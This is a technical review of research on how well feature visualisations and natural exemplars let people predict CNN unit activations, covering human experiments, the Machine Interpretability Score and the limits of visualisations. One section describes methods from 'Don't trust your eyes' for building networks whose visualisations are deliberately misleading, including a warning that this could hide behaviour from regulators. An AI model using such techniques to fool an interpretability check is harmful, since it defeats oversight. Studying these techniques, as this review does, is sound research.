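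The nine-network study collected 30 answers per unit for each kind of reference, which allows a better comparison. Units' scores with natural references were clearly correlated with their scores with synthetic references in some networks but not in others. Difficulty therefore seems to depend on the images chosen to explain a unit as well as on the unit itself. Noise in the scores weakens the measured correlations, so the true ones are probably somewhat stronger.

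### Hand-picked and randomly chosen maps

The nine hand-picked feature maps in Experiment I help test whether the clear examples in articles make feature visualisations look more helpful than they usually are. Seven came from the examples that Olah and colleagues singled out in their 2017 appendix. That appendix had no suitable example for mixed5a or mixed5b, so Borowski and colleagues chose the maps for those two layers themselves.

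People did slightly better on the hand-picked maps, but the difference was not significant for either kind of reference alone. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if selection had no effect, was 0.59 for natural references and 0.18 for synthetic ones. The effect of selection was significant when the researchers analysed both kinds together (F(1,9) = 6.14, p = 0.035), since small differences in the same direction can be easier to detect when combined. Natural references were more helpful than synthetic ones even for the hand-picked maps.

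Borowski and colleagues concluded that any effect of hand-picking is small. This is reasonable for the maps they tested, but the test is weaker evidence about hand-picking in general. The 9 in F(1,9) comes from the ten participants, so the analysis addresses whether the result would generalise to other people viewing these maps, not to other hand-picked maps. All nine hand-picked maps also came from the pooling branch, which may explain some of the difference. And with natural references, people averaged 92% overall, which left little room for hand-picking to raise their scores.

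The comparison also used extreme query images. Nobody has tested whether, or by how much, a unit that looks interpretable in an article is easier than others to predict on ordinary photographs.

### Concentrated and sparse activations

Looking at the images may be a poor way to tell which units will be easy, and some measurable property of the unit might work better. Zimmermann and colleagues tested two ideas about this using the answers from the nine-network study.

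They first tested whether a unit is easier to predict when its activation is concentrated in one part of the image. An eye in one corner, for example, might be easier to notice than a faint pattern spread over the whole picture. They compared each unit's score with the local contrast in its feature map, averaged over ImageNet's validation photographs. The rank correlations were weak, ranging from −0.24 to 0.14 across the networks.

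The other idea was that a rarely active unit should be easier to predict, because it probably responds to something specific. The researchers measured inactivity in two ways, as the share of positions in the feature map with a value of 0 or below, and as the share of photographs for which the whole map was at 0 or below. Neither measure was strongly related to the scores.

Both ideas concern where or how often a unit is active, not what the images show. A unit that responds to dogs' faces could be as sparse and concentrated as one that responds to a texture with no name. The next attempt compared the images themselves.

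### The Machine Interpretability Score

*Identifying interpretable visual features in artificial and biological neural systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) proposed an automatic measure of this kind, based on image similarity and checked against human answers. The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS), which Zimmermann and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2024, follows the two-choice task more closely. A program receives the same 18 reference images and two query images as a human participant and calculates its probability of choosing correctly.

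The program measures the similarity of two images with DreamSim, which uses several vision networks to convert each image into a list of numbers and then takes the cosine between the lists. DreamSim's developers adjusted those networks to agree with people's judgements of which images look alike, so the score reflects human judgement even though nobody has to look at the unit being scored.

For each trial, the calculation is:

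1. Find the average similarity between each query image and the nine strongly activating references, and between each query image and the nine weakly activating references. Write this average as s(q, E), where q is the query image and E is the set of references.
2. For each query image, subtract its similarity to the weakly activating references from its similarity to the strongly activating ones.
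3. Subtract the result for the incorrect query image from the result for the correct one. This gives

Δ = [s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₊, E₋)] − [s(q₋, E₊) − s(q₋, E₋)]

where the plus signs mark the strongly activating images and the minus signs the weakly activating ones.

4. Convert Δ into a probability with

p = σ(α · Δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and gives 0.5 when Δ is 0. The constant α sets how quickly the probability rises with Δ. The MIS is the average of p over 20 trials for the same unit.

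Suppose the unit responds to feathers, and the similarities in one trial are as follows:

| Query image | Similarity to strongly activating references | Similarity to weakly activating references | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owl (correct) | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Saucepan | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.30 |

Then Δ = 0.30 − (−0.30) = 0.60. Zimmermann and colleagues give α as 0.16, and their formula multiplies Δ by α. The result is σ(0.096) ≈ 0.52, barely better than guessing, although the owl is clearly the better match. Dividing Δ by 0.16 instead gives σ(3.75) ≈ 0.98.

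Only dividing Δ by 0.16 fits the published results. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so Δ cannot exceed 4, and multiplying it by 0.16 gives a probability of at most σ(0.64) ≈ 0.65. The researchers report units with an average score of 0.99, which division gives when Δ is about 0.74. An earlier workshop version, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), has the same formula, so the slip probably dates from the first draft. The slip hardly affects comparisons between units, because a larger Δ gives a higher probability either way.

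The researchers chose the constant α so that the scores covered roughly the same range as human scores. It is the only number they fitted, and they used only 5% of the units in IMI, the dataset of human answers from the nine-network study, to do so. This leaves little room for the score to match the human data merely through tuning.

Rearranging the formula shows that the program, like a person, can succeed by elimination:

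Δ = [s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₋, E₊)] + [s(q₋, E₋) − s(q₊, E₋)]

The first bracket is large when the correct image looks more like the strongly activating references than the incorrect one does. The second is large when the incorrect image looks more like the weakly activating references. If the owl and the saucepan resembled the strongly activating references equally, the first bracket would be 0. But if the saucepan had a similarity of 0.60 to the weakly activating references and the owl only 0.20, Δ would still be 0.40 and the probability, with division, about 0.92. A high MIS therefore does not guarantee that the strongly activating images have anything in common.

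Averaging over the references also penalises polysemantic units. Suppose five references show cats and four show cars, and a photograph of a cat has a similarity of 0.6 to the cats and 0.2 to the cars. Its average similarity is about 0.42, compared with 0.6 if all nine references showed cats. A person might notice the cats and ignore the cars.

### Checking the score against people

Across all the units in IMI, the MIS correlated at 0.80 with the share of people who answered correctly, far higher than any correlation with contrast or sparseness. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated the highest achievable correlation, the noise ceiling, at 0.82. The ceiling is below 1 because each human score comes from only about 30 answers, so even a perfect prediction of people's true chance of answering correctly would not match the measured scores exactly.

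They calculated this ceiling by simulation, but their appendix seems to misdescribe how. According to it, they drew random answers for each unit, using its human score as the probability of being right, and then correlated the simulated scores with the MIS. This would add more noise to the human scores, so the correlation should on average be below 0.80. They may instead have used the MIS as the probability, which would show how well a perfect MIS could do. The value of 0.82 is plausible, but the gap between it and 0.80 is too small to support a strong conclusion.

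Replacing DreamSim with LPIPS or DISTS, older similarity measures that rely on much older vision networks, lowered the correlation per unit to 0.50 and 0.70 respectively. But all three measures correlated strongly with human scores when both were averaged over each network. The correlation of 0.98 between network averages is therefore a less demanding test than it looks. It also covers 14 conditions, because two of the nine networks appear in several settings. These settings presumably include the versions with harder query images, whose low human scores would widen the range of scores and make a high correlation easier to reach.

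A more convincing test used predictions made in advance. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated the MIS for all units in InceptionV1 and ResNet-50 that people had not yet judged, and selected the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each network. The highest-scoring units averaged 0.99 in both networks, while the lowest-scoring averaged 0.63 in InceptionV1 and 0.59 in ResNet-50. The researchers then recruited 236 people on Mechanical Turk to do the two-choice task with these units and natural references.

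People scored significantly higher on the units predicted to be easy than on randomly chosen units, and significantly lower on those predicted to be hard. Their scores were close to the predicted values. The correlation per unit in the new data was 0.85, slightly higher than before. This is unsurprising because the selection left out the middling units, which are hardest to rank. Because the researchers chose the units before anyone had judged them, the result can't come from fitting the score to existing answers. It shows that image similarity predicts human performance, but not that people compare images in the same way as the score does.

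The tests per unit used natural references. For synthetic references, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated only the comparison of network averages, with α unchanged. The correlation between the MIS and the human averages was 0.95. The average MIS ranged from roughly 0.55 to 0.70, well below the values for natural references, in line with the human results. But network averages are a weak test, so it is unclear whether the MIS can identify which individual units have helpful synthetic images.

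DreamSim's correlation with human scores is already close to the noise ceiling, so the existing data could hardly show that another similarity measure is better. To show this, researchers would first need more human answers per unit.

### Patterns across 835 networks

Scoring a whole network takes less than an hour on average on a graphics card. This let Zimmermann and colleagues score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. They estimated that doing the same with human participants would cost over a billion dollars.

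The best units were about equally easy to predict in every network, with scores of around 0.95 at the 95th percentile. Networks differed mainly in how hard their worst units were to predict. In the networks with the widest spread, the scores formed two groups: a large one similar to that in other networks, and a smaller one just above 0.5, made up mostly of units that people would probably be unable to predict. These hard units account for much of the difference between network averages, so an average of 0.85 does not mean that a typical unit is slightly unclear.

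With so many units, a pattern by depth also appeared. The average MIS started high, fell over the first fifth of the network, rose steadily after that and dropped again in the last tenth. This curve fits the faint pattern in Experiment I well. InceptionV1 has three convolutional layers before its first module, and each module is two layers deep. The first module, mixed3a, is therefore about a fifth of the way through the network's 22 layers, near the low point of the curve. Mixed5b is in the last tenth, where the average drops again. The agreement could still be a coincidence, because people judged few units in each module.

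MIS generally rose with depth, with a correlation of 0.85 for convolutional and linear layers. This number overstates how well depth predicts a particular layer's score, because the researchers sorted the layers into 30 groups by depth and correlated the group averages, which removes most of the variation within each group. In a preprint of the same work, when Zimmermann and colleagues sorted the units in IMI into 20 groups by MIS, the correlation between MIS and human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.99 for the same data.

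Wider layers, those with more units relative to the rest of their network, also had higher scores on average. The superposition hypothesis could explain this. It holds that when a network represents more features than it has units, some units must represent several features, which makes them polysemantic. A wider layer has more units, so its features should have to share them less. The correlation between width and MIS was 0.94 for convolutional and linear layers, but this comes from only five groups of layers. It was 0.41 for batch normalisation layers. The researchers acknowledge that some of the apparent effect of width could be an effect of depth, because later layers in CNNs are usually wider.

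Layer type mattered less. Linear layers scored highest, followed by convolutional layers, batch normalisation and layer normalisation. With millions of units, even these small differences were statistically significant.

Separating the shared features tests more directly whether sharing makes units hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder does this with a small extra network that re-expresses a layer's activations using a larger set of artificial units, only a few of which are active at once. In a layer of ResNet-50 with a fairly low average MIS of 0.854, an autoencoder with ten times as many units as the layer raised the average to as much as 0.922. In the 3×3 branch of mixed4b in InceptionV1, where the original units already averaged 0.912, using an autoencoder brought no clear benefit. This suggests that shared features account for some of the difficulty in the ResNet-50 layer, but two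 layers are too few to say how common this is.

The MIS does not show whether a unit scores low because it has several clear themes or one obscure theme. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes separate measures of "clarity", which is how easy it is to see a common theme in the example images, and "polysemanticity", which is whether the images contain several distinct kinds of content. The distinction matters for choosing reference images because two sets of photographs could explain a unit with two clear themes, but probably not a unit with an obscure one.

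The trade-off between accuracy and MIS across networks also appeared within a single network during training. Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 100 passes through ImageNet and calculated the MIS after each pass. The average MIS rose to about 0.93 after the first pass, mainly because of the later layers, then declined over the rest of training while accuracy kept improving. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as a blue background that makes a fish more likely, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder for people to recognise.

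The average MIS was above 0.5 even before training, when the weights were still random. Many units happened to depend strongly on colour, and two sets of photographs with different colours are easy to tell apart. A high score therefore means that the images that activate a unit most look different from those that activate it least, but not that the unit does anything useful for the network.

Researchers have since applied the MIS beyond CNN units. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) applies it to four vision networks, language models, and 168 neurons recorded in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. For language models, it replaces image similarity with similarity in meaning. It also uses 100 reference items instead of nine, far more than participants saw in the two-choice task. The human answers behind the MIS all concern image classifiers, so they do not show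 how well people could predict what activates a neuron in the brain or a unit in a language model.

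## Experts, lay people and their own impressions

If reading feature visualisations is a skill, as Cammarata and colleagues suggested, the modest scores with synthetic images might be due more to a lack of training than to the images. Borowski and colleagues therefore compared experts with lay people in Experiment II. As far as they knew, earlier studies of explanation methods had tested only one group or the other.

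### The comparison in Experiment II

Ten of the 23 participants counted as experts because they knew about CNNs or had worked with them. Most of them were also familiar with feature visualisation. The other 13 were lay people. None of the participants knew the aim of the study.

The first author explained the task to each participant in person and, for lay people, used simpler wording about a computer program's "favorite images". Both groups saw the same images, so neither had an easier test.

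The researchers compared the scores with an analysis of variance. Its result, F, is large when a difference is large relative to the variation between people. When there is no true difference, F is about 1 on average. The 21 in F(1,21) is the number of participants minus the number of groups.

| Comparison | F(1,21) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Experts against lay people | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| Natural against synthetic references | 230.2 | below 0.001 |
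| Whether the advantage of natural references differed between the groups | 0.4 | 0.53 |

Borowski and colleagues expected a difference between experts and lay people, but found no significant one. Both groups did better with photographs than with synthetic images. There was no sign that this advantage was smaller among experts, as it should have been if they had a special ability to read synthetic images.

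The researchers also divided the experts from both experiments into three levels. Those at level 1 knew about CNNs but not feature visualisation, those at level 2 had heard or read about it, and those at level 3 had used it. With synthetic references, scores fell from level 1 to level 3 in Experiment I but rose in Experiment II. With natural references, experts at level 2 scored highest in both experiments.

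These patterns probably mean little, because some subgroups contained only one person. Someone whose true accuracy was 82% could easily, by chance, score from 71% to 93% on the 45 synthetic trials of Experiment I.

Professional background made no clear difference in Experiment I, where computational neuroscientists scored about the same as specialists in computer vision and machine learning. The researchers had thought the neuroscientists might have an advantage, because many of them work with images optimised to excite neurons in monkeys or rodents.

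### How much 23 people can rule out

Experts and lay people did not differ significantly, but expertise could still have a modest effect that this experiment missed. With groups of 10 and 13, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if it is about 1.2 times the standard deviation of individual scores. Chance alone would make a person's score on 160 trials vary by about 3 percentage points, and differences in ability would add to that. If the standard deviation was 5 points, the groups would have had to differ by about 6 points for the test to have that 80% chance. The observed F of 0.6 is also compatible with a true difference of up to about 6 points.

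The experiment is better suited to testing whether experts benefit more than lay people from synthetic images in particular. This comparison uses the gap between each person's scores with the two kinds of reference, so general skill at the task doesn't matter. An F of 230.2 means that the average advantage of photographs was about 15 times its standard error (√230.2 ≈ 15.2). If the advantage averaged 14 points, halfway between the gaps in the simplest and fullest layouts, its standard error was about 0.9 points. The standard error of the difference between the two groups' advantages is about twice that, so the advantage of photographs probably differed between experts and lay people by no more than about 5 points. General experience with CNNs might slightly narrow the gap between photographs and synthetic images, but it is very unlikely to close it.

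The task may also have given experts little chance to use their knowledge. Participants judged which photograph looked more like the reference images, and lay people have as much practice as anyone at recognising fur or stripes. Feedback after every trial would have helped newcomers catch up. Nobody told participants which layer a unit came from. An expert who knew that a unit was in mixed3a might have looked for stripes and colours and ignored the objects, but the label would mean nothing to a lay person. Borowski and colleagues suggested telling future participants which layer each unit is in.

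A ceiling on the scores is a less convincing explanation, because experts did not stand out even with synthetic references, which left plenty of room to do better. In the fullest layout, participants averaged 72% with synthetic references, compared with 91% with natural ones, where experts had little room to improve on the average.

The researchers drew the test units at random from several thousand, and none of the experts had special knowledge of them. Someone who has spent months studying one family of units, as Cammarata and colleagues did with curve detectors, may interpret a picture of such a unit far better than someone who has only used the software. Experiment II compared people who were generally familiar with CNNs to people who weren't, so it didn't measure how much a specialist in particular units would gain.

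### A later comparison with larger groups

Experts did have an advantage in one task in *CRAFT* (2022), which presents a method for explaining networks through combinations of units, called concepts, instead of single units. In the task, 36 people who worked in machine learning and 37 with no expertise in it saw five photo crops, four of which belonged to the same concept, and had to find the odd one out. Experts scored 70% and lay people 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. With narrower concepts, the scores were 75% and 67%.

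*CRAFT* reports no statistical test of the difference between the groups. Each score comes from about 550 answers, so gaps of 8 or 9 points would be about three standard errors if every answer were independent. Answers from the same person are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than this suggests. The experts had also responded to an announcement in the researchers' own laboratory and company, so they may have been more motivated or known more about the method. In a second task, which asked whether an image fitted better with a broad or a narrow concept, the groups chose the narrow one almost equally often (76% and 75% of the time).

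The result suggests that expertise, or something that goes with it, can help people see what a set of images has in common. But participants saw only pieces of photographs, so the result doesn't show whether experts are better at interpreting synthetic images.

Zimmermann and colleagues cited the result of Experiment II in 2021 as one reason to recruit workers online. The two authors who took their occlusion test scored only slightly higher than the workers. If experts do have a small general advantage, online studies slightly underestimate what specialists can do with either kind of image, but the comparison between photographs and synthetic images should hardly be affected.

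### Ratings and interviews

Borowski and colleagues also asked people how intuitive they found the synthetic images. At the start of both experiments, participants saw synthetic images of a unit together with photographs that activated it strongly. They rated how well the synthetic images explained the photographs on a slider from −100 ("not intuitive") to +100 ("intuitive"). Everyone rated the same three units, one each from mixed3a, mixed4b and mixed5b. All three were among the examples that Olah and colleagues had picked out as interpretable, which should have favoured high ratings.

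The ratings varied widely between participants and averaged close to neutral. In Experiment II, participants rated the same units again after 80 main trials with synthetic references and 80 with natural ones. The ratings rose slightly on average, but the increase was significant only for the unit from mixed4b. Practice therefore did not reliably make synthetic images seem more intuitive, though three units are too few to show how often it might do so.

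In the interviews, participants said that some synthetic images made sense to them and that others did not match any concept they could understand. A few found synthetic images exhausting. Four said their first "gut feeling" about these images was more reliable than longer thought.

The experiments did not test whether these four were right. People tend to answer easy trials quickly, so a link between fast answers and correct ones would not show that thinking for longer lowers accuracy. A proper test would limit viewing time on randomly chosen trials. Participants in the online replication spent less time on synthetic trials than the laboratory group and scored lower, which does not support the idea, but the two groups also differed in other ways.

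It is also unclear whether people who rated the images as intuitive could use them to make predictions, because the three rated units did not appear in the main trials. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal collected ratings and predictions for the same explanations, though their models classified film reviews and census records instead of images. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether an explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". They then predicted the model's output for an altered version of the input.

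Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more correct predictions. For the film reviews, they estimated with 95% confidence that raising a rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. The range for the census records was almost the same. These ranges are too wide to exclude a useful relationship. If each step on the scale added 5 points, accuracy would be about 30 points higher for explanations rated 7 than for those rated 1. Hase and Bansal said they had not shown that there was no link.

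### Confidence and correct answers

The nine-network study gives more direct evidence about images, because participants rated their confidence in each answer. Zimmermann and colleagues compared the accuracy of the least and most confident answers. With natural references, the most confident answers were more often correct for almost all of the networks. With synthetic references, which they tested on seven networks, this was true of only two, "if at all". Participants were also more confident overall with natural references for every network.

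Lower accuracy alone would not be expected to break the link between confidence and correctness. In the signal detection model used earlier, participants choose the query image that gives the stronger impression of resemblance. Suppose that confidence depends on the size of the difference, m, between the two impressions. The probability of a correct answer is then

P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(−m·d′))

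The table shows what the model predicts for a small and a large difference between impressions, at the two accuracies from the online replication.

| Overall accuracy | Correct when m = 0.5 | Correct when m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 84% (d′ = 1.4) | 67% | 94% |
| 65% (d′ = 0.5) | 56% | 73% |

Even at 65% accuracy, answers based on a large difference should be correct 17 percentage points more often than those based on a small one. If confidence does not follow this pattern for synthetic images, at least one of the model's assumptions must be wrong. Perhaps participants sometimes see a strong resemblance in something that has little to do with the unit's response. For example, the diversity term might add eyes to the synthetic images, and a participant might then confidently choose a photograph of a face.

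There are more mundane explanations. Some people may click "very confident" on nearly every trial regardless of how sure they are, which would weaken the link between confidence and accuracy when the researchers combine everyone's answers. But this should also affect photographs, where the link was visible. A weak link could also have gone unnoticed in individual networks. Each network had 2,520 answers with synthetic references, but the comparison left out those with the middle rating. If 500 answers remained at each of the other two levels, the difference in accuracy would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a true difference of 4 or 5 points could easily be missed.

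The result matters to researchers who use feature visualisations in their work, because they usually aren't shown the right answer. They look at an image, decide what the unit responds to and stop when the explanation seems to make sense. With photographs, that feeling is some guide to whether they can predict the unit's response. The evidence suggests that it is a poor guide with synthetic images, so a researcher who keeps only the images that seem clear may not be keeping the ones that lead to correct predictions. Confidence in a choice between two photographs is not quite the same as a feeling of understanding a unit, but no study has shown that the feeling of understanding is more reliable. Researchers can check their understanding by writing down which of several new photographs should activate the unit most, then running the photographs through the network.

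Some recent work still relies on impressions. In part of the user study in *VITAL*, people rated, on a five-point scale, how well synthetic images matched a set of reference images and how interpretable they were. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 participants looked at images for each feature and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether it was interpretable. The researchers recruited them to reduce the bias of judging their own results. This does help with that bias, but a "Yes" doesn't show that the person could predict what activates the feature.

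## Explanations for the advantage of natural images

Photographs helped people more than synthetic images in all seven networks that Zimmermann and colleagues tested with both, and experience with CNNs made no clear difference. The two-choice task may favour photographs, synthetic images may activate a unit differently from photographs, or people may be bad at reading unfamiliar textures. These explanations could all be partly right, and existing experiments don't separate them cleanly.

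### Photographs as both references and queries

The two query images in every trial were photographs. Participants with natural references therefore compared photographs with photographs, while those with synthetic references had to find in a photograph something they had seen only in an artificial image. Borowski and colleagues anticipated the objection that this gives natural references an unfair advantage. They replied that people explaining a network mainly want to know how its units behave on real images, so the test should use real images. They added that proponents of synthetic images had claimed these should capture more precisely what a unit responds to, because they are not restricted to the natural image distribution. That precision, if real, should also help people make predictions about photographs.

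This reply justifies the test as a measure of usefulness, because natural exemplars better help people predict a unit's response to photographs that activate it very strongly or very weakly. But it doesn't explain why. Synthetic images might convey the feature well, and participants might fail only when they have to recognise it in a photograph. Using synthetic images as queries could test this, but none of the experiments by Borowski, Zimmermann and their colleagues did so.

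### Matching pictures without knowing the feature

Natural references can also lead people to the right answer without showing them what the unit responds to. For example, people can match a photograph of an owl in a tree to photographs of other birds in trees because the scenes look alike. They cannot do this with a synthetic image of feathers, which contains no animals or branches.

The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) makes this plausible. It only compares whole images and has no information about why a unit responds, yet it predicts people's scores well. Zimmermann and colleagues found that it also shows a similar advantage for photographs.

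This doesn't prove that people only compare pictures. When a unit's references clearly have something in common, a similarity rule and a person who understands the feature should both do well, so their scores would rise and fall together even if people did understand the feature. For some units, there is also no real difference between matching pictures and understanding the feature. If a unit responds to blue, for example, a participant who picks the bluer photograph has found the feature.

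An earlier test with a simpler rule suggests that people match more than colours and textures. Klindt and colleagues gave the same two-choice trials to a program based on LPIPS, an older measure of image similarity. The program agreed with human scores for the early layers of ResNet-50 but was less accurate for later ones. In later layers, participants may have relied on what the photographs showed, such as birds or vehicles, which they could do without identifying the part of the bird that activated the unit.

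If participants recognised the same kind of object in a query and its references, the photographs should often have the same ImageNet label. In the 2021 study by Zimmermann and colleagues, they rarely did. This counts against the simplest form of matching, in which a participant sees several barn owls and picks another barn owl. It is only partial evidence, though, because ImageNet has separate labels for more than 100 breeds of dog, so a terrier and a spaniel count as different though both are dogs. The finding also concerns the occlusion task, which used photographs from a different part of ImageNet than the original two-choice experiments did.

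The scores in the occlusion task fit the matching explanation better, since the advantage of natural references disappeared where overall resemblance could not help.

### Networks built to show misleading pictures

Synthetic images might also be less helpful because they activate a unit through combinations of earlier units that photographs rarely activate. Such an image could accurately show what activates the unit through those combinations but be of little help in predicting how it responds to photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues investigated this in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024). They began by building networks in which synthetic images and photographs activate a unit through unrelated routes.

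Their first method adds a small "fooling circuit" to a trained network. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. The aim is a new unit, A, that responds to feathers in photographs but produces a doughnut when someone visualises it. The circuit also needs a classifier, E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. Two intermediate units, B and C, then combine these values:

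B = max(0, D − k·E)

C = max(0, F + k·E − k)

A = B + C

The constant k is larger than any activation of D or F. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0 and C equals F. For a synthetic image, E is 0, so B equals D and C is 0. If k is 100 and a photograph of a gull gives F = 8 and D = 1, then B = max(0, 1 − 100) = 0 and C = max(0, 8 + 100 − 100) = 8, so A responds to the gull exactly as the feather unit does. During feature visualisation, A equals D at every step, so the gradient only makes the image more like a doughnut.

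The circuit depends on E recognising synthetic images at every stage, from the initial noise to the finished picture. The researchers trained a small CNN to do this, using about 1.28 million photographs and 472,500 synthetic images, including unfinished ones. It classified 99.49% of new images correctly, and was just as accurate when they switched off the random shifts and rotations used in feature visualisation, although this changed the pictures substantially.

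They then added the circuit to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, so that each unit's visualisation was replaced by that of the unit 100 places away. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make a unit's visualisation show the Mona Lisa by storing the picture in the weights of a single filter.

The other method needs no classifier. It relies on synthetic images usually activating units much more strongly than photographs do. The researchers added an extra component, which they called a silent unit, to each unit in one layer of ResNet-50, with a threshold so high that no photograph could activate it. Feature visualisation pushes activation above that threshold, and the silent unit then dominates the resulting image. All 512 units in the layer had nearly identical visualisations, while the network's accuracy did not change.

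An adversarially trained ResNet-50 was slightly harder to manipulate in this way, because its synthetic images and photographs produced more similar activations. Some units responded slightly more to a photograph than to the synthetic image. The researchers had to lower the threshold to the 99th percentile of activations, which reduced accuracy from 63.9% to 63.8%.

These manipulations show that a feature visualisation can be completely unrelated to a unit's behaviour on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues warn that a company could use such manipulations to hide something from a regulator who relies on feature visualisations. However, nobody had manipulated the networks used in the human experiments. Participants who saw synthetic images for units in those networks predicted responses to photographs better than chance, so the images must have had some connection with the units' normal behaviour.

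With a lower threshold, around the 95th percentile, the silent-unit method could also change which photographs activate a unit most. The possibility of building a misleading network is therefore no reason to expect natural exemplars to be more helpful than synthetic images in an ordinary network.

### How an ordinary network responds to synthetic images

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether something similar happens without manipulation by comparing the activations that photographs and synthetic images produce in each layer of an ordinary InceptionV1. They used visualisations of units in the last layer because each of these units represents one ImageNet class, so it is clear what the unit should respond to. If a visualisation of the "cat" unit explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same earlier units as photographs of cats do.

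For each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations for two images. They did this for pairs of photographs from the same class, pairs from different classes, and pairs of a photograph and a synthetic image for the same class. They then put the last of these on a common scale:

R = (S_synthetic − S_different)/(S_same − S_different)

Each S is an average correlation. R is 1 if a synthetic image of a cat resembles photographs of cats as much as those photographs resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them only as much as photographs of aeroplanes do. For example, if the average correlation is 0.30 between two photographs of cats, 0.20 between a photograph of a cat and one of an aeroplane, and 0.21 between a photograph of a cat and a synthetic image of a cat, R is 0.1.

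Comparing all the validation photographs in all 138 layers and sub-layers would have taken about 1,800 years of computing. The researchers instead used ten randomly chosen classes, with ten synthetic images for each, and calculated only a sample of the correlations. They left out photographs the network had misclassified.

R stayed close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same pattern. For most of the network, synthetic images of a class were about as different from its photographs as photographs of an unrelated class were. The synthetic images were optimised to activate a unit in the last layer, so activity in the layers just before it will probably look more like the activity for a photograph of the right class, however the image activates the unit. The late rise therefore does not show that the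 network's processing of synthetic images and photographs converges.

A reviewer asked whether the synthetic images failed this check because they differ from the photographs the network learned from. The researchers repeated the comparison with baselines from two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but networks are 10–15% less accurate on it. NINCO contains only objects that are not in any ImageNet class. In both collections, photographs of the same class resembled one another much more than synthetic images resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. Ordinary differences between photograph collections therefore can't explain the result, though synthetic images may be much further from the training data than either collection is.

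Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images, and suggest that this may explain the human results. The check gives good evidence that the network as a whole responds differently to synthetic and natural images, but there are three reasons to be careful about concluding more than that.

The human experiments tested units in the middle of the network, not the last layer. An image optimised for a unit in mixed4a only has to pass through the layers before mixed4a, and nobody has published the same comparison for such units. The late rise in R suggests that synthetic images may resemble photographs more in the layers just before the unit they target, whichever layer that unit is in.

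The scale can also exaggerate small differences. The researchers excluded layers in which the two baselines differed by less than 0.01, but a layer with a difference of 0.02 would have remained, and there a change of 0.01 in the correlation with synthetic images would move R by 0.5. They smoothed the curve over several layers to reduce this noise, so the general pattern is more reliable than the value for any one layer.

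The last reason is that a synthetic image would also lose points if it perfectly isolated the cause of a response. Photographs of birds resemble one another partly because they contain sky and branches, and a picture of feathers alone would not activate the units that respond to sky and branches. Geirhos and colleagues give the reverse example, in which a unit responds to grass but its visualisation shows realistic cows standing on grass. This picture would pass the check although it suggests the wrong cause. Missing backgrounds probably do not explain the whole result, because a good picture of a bird should still contain feathers, eyes and wings. It should therefore resemble photographs of birds more than photographs of aeroplanes do in the layers that respond to parts of objects.

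Natural exemplars pass the check automatically because the network processes them as it does other photographs. This gives them an advantage if the way the network processes an image affects how well people predict from it. But people see only the picture, not the activations it produces, and no experiment has tested whether synthetic images with a higher R lead to better predictions.

In the nine-network study by Zimmermann and colleagues, adversarial training made synthetic images more helpful. Geirhos and colleagues found that synthetic and natural images produced more similar activations in an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Together, these findings offer some indirect support for the idea that synthetic images help less because networks process them differently from natural images. But people could also find the synthetic images from adversarially trained networks more helpful simply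 because they are clearer.

### What a unit's extremes can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also proved when feature visualisation guarantees that a viewer can predict a unit's activation. They treat a unit as a function that maps an image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, to an activation between 0 and 1. They assume that feature visualisation works perfectly and gives the viewer the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two activation values. The viewer may use any method to predict the activations of other images from this information.

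A viewer who does not understand the unit can still predict an activation halfway between the lowest and the highest, and this will never be wrong by more than half the range. According to the main theorem, no other method can guarantee a smaller error for an arbitrary neural network.

The proof compares two functions with the same extremes. Suppose the image is a single pixel, and the activation is lowest (0) when it is black and highest (1) when it is white. One unit could stay at 0 until the pixel is mid-grey and then rise steadily to 1. Another could rise steadily to 1 by mid-grey and stay there. A viewer who knows only the extremes can't tell these units apart, but their activations for mid-grey are 0 and 1. Any prediction for mid-grey is therefore off by at least 0.5 for one of them. A related theorem uses the same pair to show that the viewer can't be sure whether an activation is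 closer to the minimum or the maximum.

Knowing more about the unit helps surprisingly little:

| What the viewer knows about the unit | Guaranteed to predict the activation? | Guaranteed to tell whether it is closer to the maximum or minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is part of a neural network, even a trained one | No | No |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It only rises, or only falls, as pixels get brighter | No | No |
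| It is convex (shaped like a bowl) | No | No |
| Its activation can't change faster than a known rate | No | Only if that rate is low |
| It is linear, with two or more inputs | No | No |
| It is linear, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Even a linear unit can be ambiguous, as two versions of the vertical-edge filter show. Suppose one has weights of 5, 1 and 1 down its right column and the other has 1, 1 and 5, while both have −1 down the left and 0 in the middle. Both have their highest activation, 7, on a patch that is black on the left and white on the right, and their lowest, −3, on the reverse, so their visualisations are identical. Yet brightening only the top right pixel of a black patch raises the first filter's activation by 5 and the second's by 1.

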